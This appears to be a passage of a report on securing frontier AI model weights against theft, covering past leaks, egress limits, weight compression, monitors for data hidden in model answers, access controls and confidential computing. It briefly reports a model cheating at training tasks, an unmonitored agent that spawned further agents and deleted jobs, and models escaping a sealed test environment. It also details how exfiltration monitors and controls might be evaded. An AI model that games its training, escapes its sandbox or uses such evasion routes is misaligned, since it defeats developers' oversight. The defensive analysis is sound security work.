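The trade in stolen hacking tools is a closer parallel to the theft of a dangerous model. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* describes US sanctions imposed in February 2026 on the Russian broker Operation Zero over the theft and resale of American cyber tools. The tools were very probably those that Peter Williams, an executive at a division of the defence contractor L3Harris, had admitted selling to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Williams had passed whatever vetting a supplier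 of government hacking tools requires, so the case shows that a trusted and well-paid employee will sometimes sell a dangerous digital product if a buyer already exists.

The cost of a bribe would depend on whom the gang approached. Someone with $7 million from selling shares has little reason to risk prison for the $25,000 that hackers asked for Mistral's code. Support staff and data labellers earn far less, but they rarely have access to files containing weights. The most likely targets may be people in between, such as administrators at a developer or cloud host who can access the storage but don't own much of the company. If a second person had to approve sensitive copying, the gang would need to bribe two people.

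### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI sold subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories, and on 3 October 2022 it added an image generator specialised in anime. Customers could use the image model, but NovelAI kept the weights private. Within days of the launch, intruders broke into the company's code repositories and published its software and models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. NovelAI publicly acknowledged the breach on 7 October.

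The intruders started from NovelAI's code repositories and ended up with its model weights. OpenAI and Mistral seem to have avoided this kind of theft in May 2026. NovelAI published little about how the intruders did it. The theft was easier because each model was a file of only a few gigabytes, small enough to store and move much like ordinary software.

The model spread quickly because people could run it immediately. NovelAI had built it on Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights had been public since August, so hobbyists already had suitable programs and graphics cards. They also blended the stolen weights with other models, and many people believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model released soon afterwards, descends partly from NovelAI's. A blended model contains no intact copy of the original file, so searching for that file won't find the blended model.

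NovelAI could still sell convenience and keep improving its product. It stayed in business and released new versions of the generator from 2023.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Nobody broke into Meta. The source was probably an approved recipient, but Meta never publicly identified one.

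The four models together took up about 235 gigabytes, a large download at the time but possible for a patient hobbyist. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Researchers at Stanford then showed that further training could turn the smallest model into a useful chatbot for less than $600, and hobbyists reproduced the method with leaked copies.

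Meta sent takedown requests to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while continuing to give researchers access to LLaMA. The requests removed some of the easiest download links but didn't affect the BitTorrent copies. The licence had more effect on companies with something to lose by breaking it, and several groups trained open replacements so that businesses could avoid its restrictions. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

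### Miqu, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it was unusually good for a free model and its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through an interface. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 so it could quickly start working with a few customers.

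The leaked copy was quantised, and the largest of the three files was just under 50 gigabytes. Users converted it back to a 16-bit format, which didn't restore the lost precision but made it easier to fine-tune and combine with other models.

Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that could help Mistral identify which recipient had leaked it. The watermark didn't stop people who already had the model from using it. Mistral didn't insist on removing the files, and Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting the company. He could be relaxed about the leak because Mistral had better models on the way.

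The leak happened because a customer had received the weights. An employee of a Mythos Preview partner could probably have shared only a login or the model's answers.

### Why a developer can't recall a model

Developers can cancel a stolen password and rewrite compromised code, but they can't change weights that someone else has copied. Anyone with a complete copy can make more, so recalling the weights would mean tracking down every copy.

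Suppose 100 people have a leaked model and each has a 95% chance of deleting it after a legal demand. If their decisions are independent, the chance that every copy disappears is:

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

That is about 0.6%. Real leaks involve many more people, some of them anonymous or out of reach of the courts, and a model can start spreading again from a single surviving copy.

Takedowns still help reduce casual use by making a model harder to find, and the threat of a lawsuit keeps it out of most commercial products. But takedowns do least against criminals, who are already breaking the law and don't need a reputable website to share files. If the stolen model were good at finding software flaws, its developer's best remaining option might be to give more defenders access, so they could fix the flaws before the thieves found them.

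Recovery is most realistic before the thief shares anything. Ding and Li were known individuals, each with a limited number of devices and accounts, so the police could seize Ding's and a court could order Li to hand over his. Even then, recovery is uncertain, as Li's forgotten password shows.

### How a frontier model would differ

A model leaked now would typically be much larger than the earlier ones. A terabyte is about four times the size of the whole LLaMA family and at least 20 times the size of the largest Miqu file. That size probably wouldn't stop a leak from spreading, because people already download Kimi K3, which is larger, but it would limit who could use the model. Hobbyists ran NovelAI's model on a gaming computer, but few could afford to rent a server for a trillion-parameter model. Most people who downloaded one could only store it, unless someone compressed it heavily or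 distilled it into a smaller model.

Closed developers also don't normally share their newest weights with researchers or customers, which is the kind of sharing that led to the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. If a frontier model leaks, the more likely causes are therefore a break-in like NovelAI's or theft by staff at the developer or its cloud host.

Copies of a leaked model remain in circulation, but they matter less once better models are freely available. Meta released Llama 2 less than five months after the first LLaMA leak, and its freely available Llama 3 gave most Miqu users a better alternative within three months. A stolen frontier model would probably also lose its lead over free models within a year, but in that time it could be used to do more harm than an anime generator or a 2023 chatbot.

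All three leaks became known because someone published the files. A gang that wanted to use or sell a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so there would be no torrent for journalists to find. The developer itself would have to notice the copying.

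## Copying the weights out and detecting the copying

A thief who gets into a developer's network still has to move the weights out of it, and a frontier model probably takes up a terabyte or more. Moving that much data takes time and leaves traces in network and storage logs. A developer can slow the copying with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the protected network in a given time, which gives its security team longer to notice. Egress limits work best for a model that few people use, because a public model's answers may add up to terabytes a day and the limit has to let them through. A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them, at some loss of quality.

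### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a file over a network is its size divided by the transfer rate:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{size}}{\text{rate}}$$

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, which many home connections now reach, the copy takes:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

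At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days. Data centres have much faster connections than either, so without a limit the main bottleneck might be the thief's own equipment.

Criminals have reportedly stolen a terabyte or more of data from other companies, so a model's size protects it only if the transfer is slow enough for someone to stop it.

The same formula gives the limit a developer needs on outgoing data. If its security team can reliably stop an intruder within a day, a limit below about 93 megabits per second prevents the intruder from copying out a full terabyte. If the team needs 17 days, the time xAI took to find Li's copying, the limit has to be about 5 megabits per second. The limit has to apply to the whole network's combined traffic, because an intruder on a thousand servers could send a thousandth of the file from each.

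### Egress limits

Ryan Greenblatt made an early, detailed case for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Weights are too large to slip out unnoticed as emails or source code can, and counting the bits passing through a cable is much simpler than securing every computer behind it. Greenblatt suggested putting several independent counters on the same cable, so that an intruder would have to defeat all of them. He gave a 25% chance that limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

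Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights, its security systems can block the traffic. The company expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

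The announcement contains no figures, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic still listed egress limits among ten security controls in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is, the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six.

A developer can't cap outgoing data below the amount its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. If the cap were set at that level, a thief who could use all of it could copy out a model in about a day.

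The estimate seems too low because it is based on a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each taking up 500 gigabytes, when the correct figure is 2 terabytes. Correcting this while keeping Rinberg's other assumptions gives about 4 terabytes a day, which would cut the time to six hours. A commenter on the post suggests 1–10 terabytes per data centre per day, for models of 1–10 terabytes.

These are worst cases, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would notice that the service had stopped. In practice the thief could use only the spare capacity that a developer keeps for busy periods, or hide data in the answers.

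Compressing the legitimate traffic would allow a lower limit on outgoing data. A small language model on each side of the boundary can compress answers by predicting them, so that only the unpredictable parts have to cross. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that adapting the small model to the subject roughly doubled the compression. In Rinberg's tests on real chatbot conversations, answers shrank to 18% of their size with a general model and 9% with adapted ones. He estimates that this would extend the time needed to copy out the weights from one day to between five and ten. At 4 terabytes a day, copying them would take one to three days.

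The same researchers had a small model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits had to leave the protected network. The small model solved 23–72% of the easier problems it had first got wrong, but only 7–38% of the harder ones. Rinberg doesn't consider the method ready for use.

An unreleased model should be much easier to protect in this way, because only staff, testers and perhaps some partners use it. Greenblatt also proposed putting researchers' own servers next to the model, so that most of what they generate would stay in the building. But developers have legitimate reasons to move whole models, such as sending one to a new cloud host. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, which an intruder could try to use.

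Egress limits do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. They also do not stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's own systems, which Greenblatt lists as a remaining concern.

### Compressing the weights

A company that compresses its own model needs the result to run quickly and well, but a thief can compress the model much more, accept the damage, and repair some of it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this could go on two small open models by comparing scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing gets about 25%.

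| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

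The best result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model did much worse, perhaps because they repaired it by training on 50 million tokens instead of a billion.

The paper's abstract claims 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", which these scores don't support. It also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold. The researchers based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do.

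If a trillion-parameter model could shrink to 1.15 bits per parameter, it would take up about 144 gigabytes. That is a seventh of its size at 8 bits, and the copying time would fall in proportion:

| Transfer rate | 1 terabyte | 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |
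| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |

Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. Brown and colleagues found some signs that larger models compress more easily. But a model that its developer already stores at 4 bits has less left to remove, so the same method would shrink it only about 3.5-fold. The thief would also have to run the compression on the victim's machines, giving the developer another unusual job to notice. Repairing a trillion-parameter model after compression would take far more hardware than running it. An extortion gang could skip the repair and threaten to publish the damaged copy.

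Compression matters most when a thief has to work slowly to avoid detection. If the chance of detection each day is $p$ and the copy takes $T$ days, the chance of finishing undetected is:

$$(1 - p)^{T}$$

Brown and colleagues considered an intruder who can send data out only inside a chatbot's ordinary text answers. Under their assumptions, copying a model of 1.8 trillion parameters would take about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days after 32-fold compression. With an assumed 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the intruder's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the chance of stealing the compressed model would be only 15%.

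The same paper estimates that one generated image per user per day raises the outgoing data about 50-fold over text alone. It suggests keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce images, sound and video, so that the language model's machines can have a much lower limit on outgoing data.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the server that runs a model could alter the model's answers to carry stolen data. An early paper, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having another language model flag improbable text. This catches crude attempts, but an intruder can hide data in text that reads normally.

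Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking the answer against what the model should have produced. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore reproduce the answer almost exactly. The check has three steps:

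1. A separate server records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of these records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates if the tokens differ more than they should.

Honest answers also differ slightly, because graphics processors round numbers differently depending on how they group the calculations. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. The verifier scores how plausible each token is given such rounding, and treats a token as most suspicious if it is both implausible under the seed and far down the model's ranking.

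The researchers ran 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations through four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most information that any attack could send without being flagged, rather than measuring how often the verifier caught particular attacks. An attack can send information only at points in an answer where the verifier would accept more than one token, and a choice between two acceptable tokens carries at most one bit.

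For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could send less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise send, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a terabyte-sized model, with about a terabyte of daily traffic, would take over 200 days instead of one. With 4 terabytes of daily traffic and weights compressed to 144 gigabytes, the theft would take only about a week at the same slowdown.

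The false-positive rate is unclear because it is 0.01 in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. A million honest tokens would produce 10,000 false flags at the first rate and 100 at the second, a difference that could decide whether a security team can use the system.

Checking answers takes less computation than producing them, because the verifier can process a whole answer at once instead of one token at a time. The verifier also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The scheme fails if an intruder can alter the records, predict which ones the verifier will check, choose the seeds, or take over the verification server. It also doesn't cover theft by other routes, such as an employee's laptop. The experiments didn't include a common technique for speeding up answers, in which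 a smaller model drafts the text.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine many slightly suspicious tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, proposed keeping a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor updates it:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} \times \bigl(1 + \lambda(A - q)\bigr)$$

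Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. The monitor uses trusted traffic to estimate $q$, an upper bound on how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. Honest answers don't raise the score on average, so it rarely gets high by chance. The monitor averages several such scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1% however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while new traffic resembles the trusted traffic used to estimate $q$.

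The researchers tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of up to 250 answers for each attack. It caught every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also tested Rinberg and colleagues' rule as an immediate alarm, a use that Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed. It missed all of the same attacks and raised a false alarm on every honest stream, which shows that detection depends heavily on how a developer combines the evidence.

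Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor found some of them on two of the models, but almost none on the other two, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Those two models also had three to four times as many honest mismatches, which make an attack harder to spot. Kimi K3 also uses only part of its parameters for each token, so frontier models may have the same problem. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the attacks they missed may be too slow to steal a whole model but could still leak small secrets, such as passwords.

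Criminals probably won't need to hide data in a model's answers unless the developer has blocked easier ways to get the weights out. Rinberg and colleagues intended their scheme mainly to raise a developer's security from SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, to SL4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. None of the break-ins at OpenAI, Mistral or Fireworks is known to have involved anything as elaborate as hiding data in answers. A strict limit on ordinary outgoing traffic would be a more important obstacle for most gangs.

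### Other signs of theft

A developer can detect some theft attempts before any data leaves by placing decoys among its checkpoints. These files look like model weights, but no training or testing job uses them. Anyone who opens one has either made a mistake or is looking for something to steal, so even a single read deserves an investigation. Decoys work best against outsiders who have to search for the weights, because an insider who knows where the real files are may never open a decoy. Developers have good reason not to disclose whether they use them.

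Reads of real checkpoints are harder to judge because many are routine. Training software reads a checkpoint after a crash, servers load the weights when they start, and researchers open them to make fine-tuned variants. A read is more suspicious if it covers every piece of a model, comes from an unfamiliar machine or account, and matches no scheduled job. Reads of complete models should be far rarer than the six million uploads and downloads Google's software recorded each day, so a security team might be able to check each unexplained one by hand.

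In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a central monitoring system that gathers logs from across the company and automatically checks them for anomalies. Anthropic also blocks attempts to write weights to cloud storage outside its own protected area. This block closes a gap in egress limits, because data copied between two customers' storage in the same cloud might never cross the developer's own connection.

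Monitoring helps only where it is switched on. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's AI use when that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft from the same cluster might have gone unnoticed.

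### Tracing a stolen model

If a model turns up elsewhere, its developer may need to prove that it is a stolen copy and find out where it leaked. The most direct way to prove copying is to compare the weights. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values, while a model trained independently has entirely different weights, even if it gives similar answers. The comparison also distinguishes a stolen copy from a model distilled from the original's outputs.

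A watermark can help identify which copy of the weights leaked. Brown and colleagues tested one that makes tiny changes to a layer's weights to record when and where the developer made the copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still recover the whole record because the watermark included enough redundancy to correct the resulting errors. If every server held a differently marked copy, the developer could trace a leaked file to the server it came from.

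The test was fairly gentle. The same researchers used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the test, to repair their compressed small model, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A criminal who compressed and retrained a stolen model might therefore destroy the mark without looking for it. Watermarking still seems worth doing because it takes so little. The paper's other two defences were weaker. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, slowed a thief less than hoped because the researchers found a way to undo much of the rearrangement.

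Comparing weights directly and checking for this kind of watermark both require a copy of the suspect weights. If a thief offers the model only through an online service, the developer would have to rely on its answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe statistical tests that check whether a service's answers could plausibly come from a particular model. Such tests could support a suspicion like the one users had about Miqu, but fine-tuning would weaken the match, and a distilled model might also resemble the original. The developer would probably need evidence from its own logs or the thief's servers to show that someone had taken the weights.

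## Controls on who and what can reach the weights

A thief can copy weights only through an account, machine or program that can read them, so developers try to keep these few. They limit how many copies exist and who has access, require a second person's approval, and let most staff use a model without touching its files. Encryption protects stored copies, but a machine must decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, although researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several versions of it. Anthropic has published a fairly specific list of its controls, and other leading developers have published less. No public test by an outsider shows how well any developer's controls would stop a criminal.

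### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

A thief can steal whichever copy of the weights is least protected, so every copy needs protection. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers, never on laptops, and moving them into a few central, closely monitored stores. This prevents thefts from forgotten research folders. It also makes other controls possible, because developers can monitor only the copies they know about.

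Selling a model increases the number of copies of its weights to protect. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so several companies' machines had to hold the weights. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expected the problem to grow as it rented more computing power from hosts whose security varied.

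Deleting old checkpoints reduces the number of copies but can hurt research. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat at its training tasks. Anthropic rolled the model back three days, to a checkpoint from before the problem, and resumed training. It could not have done this if it had kept only the newest checkpoint.

Limiting access to named people means that an account can read the weights only if its owner's current work requires it. The benefit is easy to estimate. If each account has an assumed 1% chance per year of falling into criminal hands, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ accounts does so is:

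$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

The probability is 18% for 20 accounts, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Real attackers choose their targets, so the true figures could be quite different, but a longer access list gives them more accounts to choose from.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers who train and modify models need the weights.

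Training jobs and the servers that answer customers also read weights, using automated accounts, and an intruder who takes over one of these accounts gains its permissions. Anthropic says that since April it has cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access, meaning access that stays on when nobody is using it.

The alternative is temporary access. In a plan from October 2024 that is still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), an engineer gives a reason for the request, confirms it on a physical security key and gets a colleague's approval. The engineer then receives only the permissions the job requires, for a limited time. This helps little against someone whose job involves the weights, and it depends on somebody keeping the permissions accurate. In the Mythos Preview case, contractors could reach models outside their assigned work.

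### Two-party authorisation

Two-party authorisation requires a second person's approval for every sensitive action. It is the main defence against a lone insider, and it also stops an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

Requiring approval causes delays, which matter most when a training run fails overnight and thousands of rented chips sit idle. Companies usually let someone on duty skip the approval in an emergency. Using that exception needs to trigger its own alarm, because an intruder can fake an emergency.

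Requiring a second person's approval doesn't work if that person stops checking the requests. Anthropic found a similar problem with a different kind of approval, in which its engineers review many of the commands that its coding assistant proposes. This review was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic thinks reviewers become less careful because nearly all the commands are harmless.

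Suppose an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in 20. An intruder who can keep asking has a better than even chance of success after 14 requests:

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

The developer should therefore investigate a refused request rather than simply let the requester try again. It also helps if approvers receive few requests and confirm each one with the requester by phone or in person, since an intruder may be reading the requester's messages.

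Access controls have to cover programs as well as people. An engineer who can change the software that loads a model might make it copy the weights elsewhere without requesting access to them. Anthropic's 2024 plan therefore paired two-party authorisation with mandatory review of production code.

### Hardened work devices

RAND traces the breach of LastPass, a password manager, to a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program had a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. An intruder can use an employee's computer to reach the company's most sensitive systems, so developers restrict what employees' computers can run and which machines can connect to those systems.

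Anthropic's February risk report lists three controls on access to model weights. Employees' devices run only software the company has approved (binary allowlisting). Staff sign in with physical keys that work only on the real website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems containing weights.

These measures annoy researchers, who like to try new tools and have to wait for approval. They also leave a gap that matters for AI companies, because allowlisting usually checks the program but not the scripts it runs. Engineers need approved programs, such as the Python interpreter, that run other people's scripts. The poisoned packages of 2026 ran inside such programs, so allowlisting alone might not have stopped them. Coding assistants create a similar gap.

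### Using a model without reading its files

Most employees need only a model's answers, so a developer can put the weights on a server that accepts prompts, returns text, and rejects all other requests. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account can then use the model for a while but can't copy the weights.

The Mythos Preview case suggests that this separation works, since the contractors got the model's answers but not its weights. It also shows that an interface does not prevent people from misusing the model.

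Access is harder to restrict for researchers, because studying how a model works may require seeing its internal calculations, and fine-tuning it produces a new set of weights. RAND proposes giving researchers tools that do these jobs on the server and return only the results. It also proposes that the code with access to the weights be short, offer only simple operations and use as little outside software as possible. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic also called for research tools without direct access to weights.

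Building such tools takes engineers away from research, and a new idea may need an operation the tools don't yet support. The developer must then either delay the experiment or grant an exception. In an account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI considers some exceptions vital, as long as other controls compensate for them. A patient intruder would probably look for these exceptions first.

### Encryption in storage and transit

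Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. If a technician steals a drive from a data centre, or a mistake leaves a storage area open to the internet, the thief gets data that is useless without the key. Encrypting the weights as they move between machines also prevents someone tapping the cable from reading them.

Decrypting stored weights takes little time. One core of a modern processor can decrypt several gigabytes a second, so a terabyte takes a few minutes, and loading a large model is already slow. Protecting the keys is harder. RAND recommends storing them in a separate key management system that controls who may use each key and records every use.

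Encrypting stored weights does not stop an intruder whose account is allowed to decrypt them, and it does not protect the weights while the model is running. As OpenAI points out, weights must be decrypted and deployed to be useful, and the model has to stay online for customers and researchers. During that time, the machine's administrator, or anyone who has taken over the administrator's account, could in principle read the weights from memory.

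### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to close that gap. The processor runs the model inside a protected area of memory that the operating system, the machine's administrator and the cloud host can't read. The developer keeps the decryption key elsewhere and releases it only to a machine that proves it is running the right software:

1. The chip maker builds a secret hardware key into each processor, where software can't read it, and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the processor's signature.
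2. When the protected area starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software inside. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The developer's key server sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing that number, the fingerprint and the version of its own built-in software. This proof is called attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
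4. The key server checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this protected area can read it.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there.

Large models run mainly on accelerators, which need a protected area of their own. Nvidia introduced one with its H100. The accelerator proves its identity in a similar way, and data stays encrypted as it travels from the main processor to the accelerator. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory. It relies on blocking outside access and on the memory being difficult to tap, because it sits in the same package as the H100's processor.

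Confidential computing is the control most relevant to the second Fireworks breach, in which attackers reached development machines through the company that hosted them. If those machines had used it, an attacker who controlled only the host's systems should have found the memory encrypted. An attacker who got into the Fireworks software itself could still have read whatever that software could.

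The effect on speed seems modest. In 2024, researchers at Phala, which sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical queries on an H100, and almost none for larger models. The inconvenience to engineers is greater. They can't inspect a protected program with their usual tools when it crashes, and they must add a new entry to the approved list for every update. That is manageable for a server that runs one finished model, but research code may change many times a day. The checkpoints of an unreleased model are mostly on research machines, so they may be the last to get this protection.

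Confidential computing also shifts trust to the approved software and to whoever can edit the list of approved programs. The software may contain a flaw that lets an intruder take it over. Anyone who can edit the list can add a program that copies the weights, so changes to the list need two-party authorisation too.

RAND's experts disagreed on many questions but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered it achievable soon but not ready for production. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running models with confidential computing in 2025. Confidential computing isn't among the ten controls Anthropic listed in 2026, perhaps because the company doesn't use it widely or prefers not to say.

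### Attacks on the protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated protections in Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an attestation key from an Intel processor for less than $1,000. Both worked on an older type of memory.

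TEE.fail, published later that month by researchers including members of the WireTap team, extended the approach to current memory and newer Intel and AMD processors. Stealing an attestation key does more damage than compromising one machine, because whoever holds the key can sign false reports. If a report falsely identifies an ordinary computer as a protected one, a developer's key server might send that computer the key to decrypt the weights. The researchers also used their stolen keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia accelerators, although they did not break the accelerators themselves.

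Intel and AMD replied that their designs aren't meant to withstand physical tampering with the memory, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Neither company had claimed otherwise, but this limit is a problem for anyone who buys confidential computing because they don't trust the people running the data center.

Other attacks need no tampering with hardware. Researchers at ETH Zurich described RMPocalypse, also in October 2025, and researchers at the German institute CISPA described StackWarp in January 2026. Both let a malicious host interfere with protected areas on AMD processors, and AMD issued fixes. Attestation helps enforce such fixes because a key server can refuse to send keys to a processor whose report shows an outdated version.

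Few criminals are likely to use the October attacks. They would need someone inside the data centre with time alone at the right server, or a chance to alter the server before delivery. A gang with such an accomplice might have easier ways to steal the weights. Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for remote intruders, but it also needs locked doors and trustworthy technicians.

### Isolated networks and guarded buildings

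Segmentation divides a company's network so that an intruder on an office laptop can't connect directly to the machines that hold weights. A stricter form of isolation blocks all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. Anthropic has now made this the default on its computing clusters. Malware that collects credentials on such a cluster would have trouble sending them to the attacker. The restriction also slows researchers down, because a program that downloads something while it runs will fail until somebody approves the destination.

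Software that enforces isolation can have flaws like any other software. Anthropic cites OpenAI's disclosure that OpenAI models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. A human intruder with a strong enough model could presumably do the same.

The strictest form of network isolation is an air gap, which leaves a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND would require it only at SL5, its highest security level, and only for weights that aren't being used to serve customers. Everything researchers need from outside, including software updates, would have to pass through a controlled transfer point, and strict limits on outgoing data would stop even authorised staff from copying out a large file.

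In May 2026, Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and used it mostly to measure lost productivity. The prototype did not include equally strong physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun moving other controls from the prototype into everyday systems.

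Physical security keeps people from walking out with a drive or attaching a device to a server. RAND's recommendations start with guards and visitor logs. At SL3, staff also sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices. At SL4 nobody may bring a device near the machines, and at SL5 everyone works under supervision. The stricter rules slow repairs and make the work less pleasant, and RAND found that experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity and company culture.

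A developer that rents machines can't enforce most of these controls itself and has to rely on the host's guards and vetting of technicians. Anthropic added data-centre security to its goals in October because it is building more centres of its own, which will give it more control but also more opportunities for mistakes.

### One engineer's stolen credentials

Suppose malware on an engineer's laptop has sent a criminal the engineer's password and a login token that still works. The engineer helps train an unreleased model but has no standing access to its weights. The developer uses the controls described above, including confidential computing.

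| The intruder's next step | What should stop it | How it might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in from another computer | The physical key, the approved-device rule and a ban on unapproved network locations | The intruder works through the engineer's own laptop |
| Install tools on the laptop | Allowlisting | Scripts run inside an approved program |
| Connect to the storage that holds the weights | Segmentation and the lack of standing access | The intruder waits until the engineer gets temporary access |
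| Request access in the engineer's name | Two-party authorisation | A busy colleague approves it |
| Open the files | Keys that go only to approved software on attested machines | The approved software has a flaw |
| Send the files out | Limits on storage locations and an egress limit | The intruder copies slowly and nobody notices |

The controls in the first row would stop most attempts. A stolen password does not work without the physical key, and a stolen token restricted to approved locations does not work on the criminal's own computer. Anthropic's list includes the location rule for this reason. The rule would also undermine the business of credential sellers like TeamPCP.

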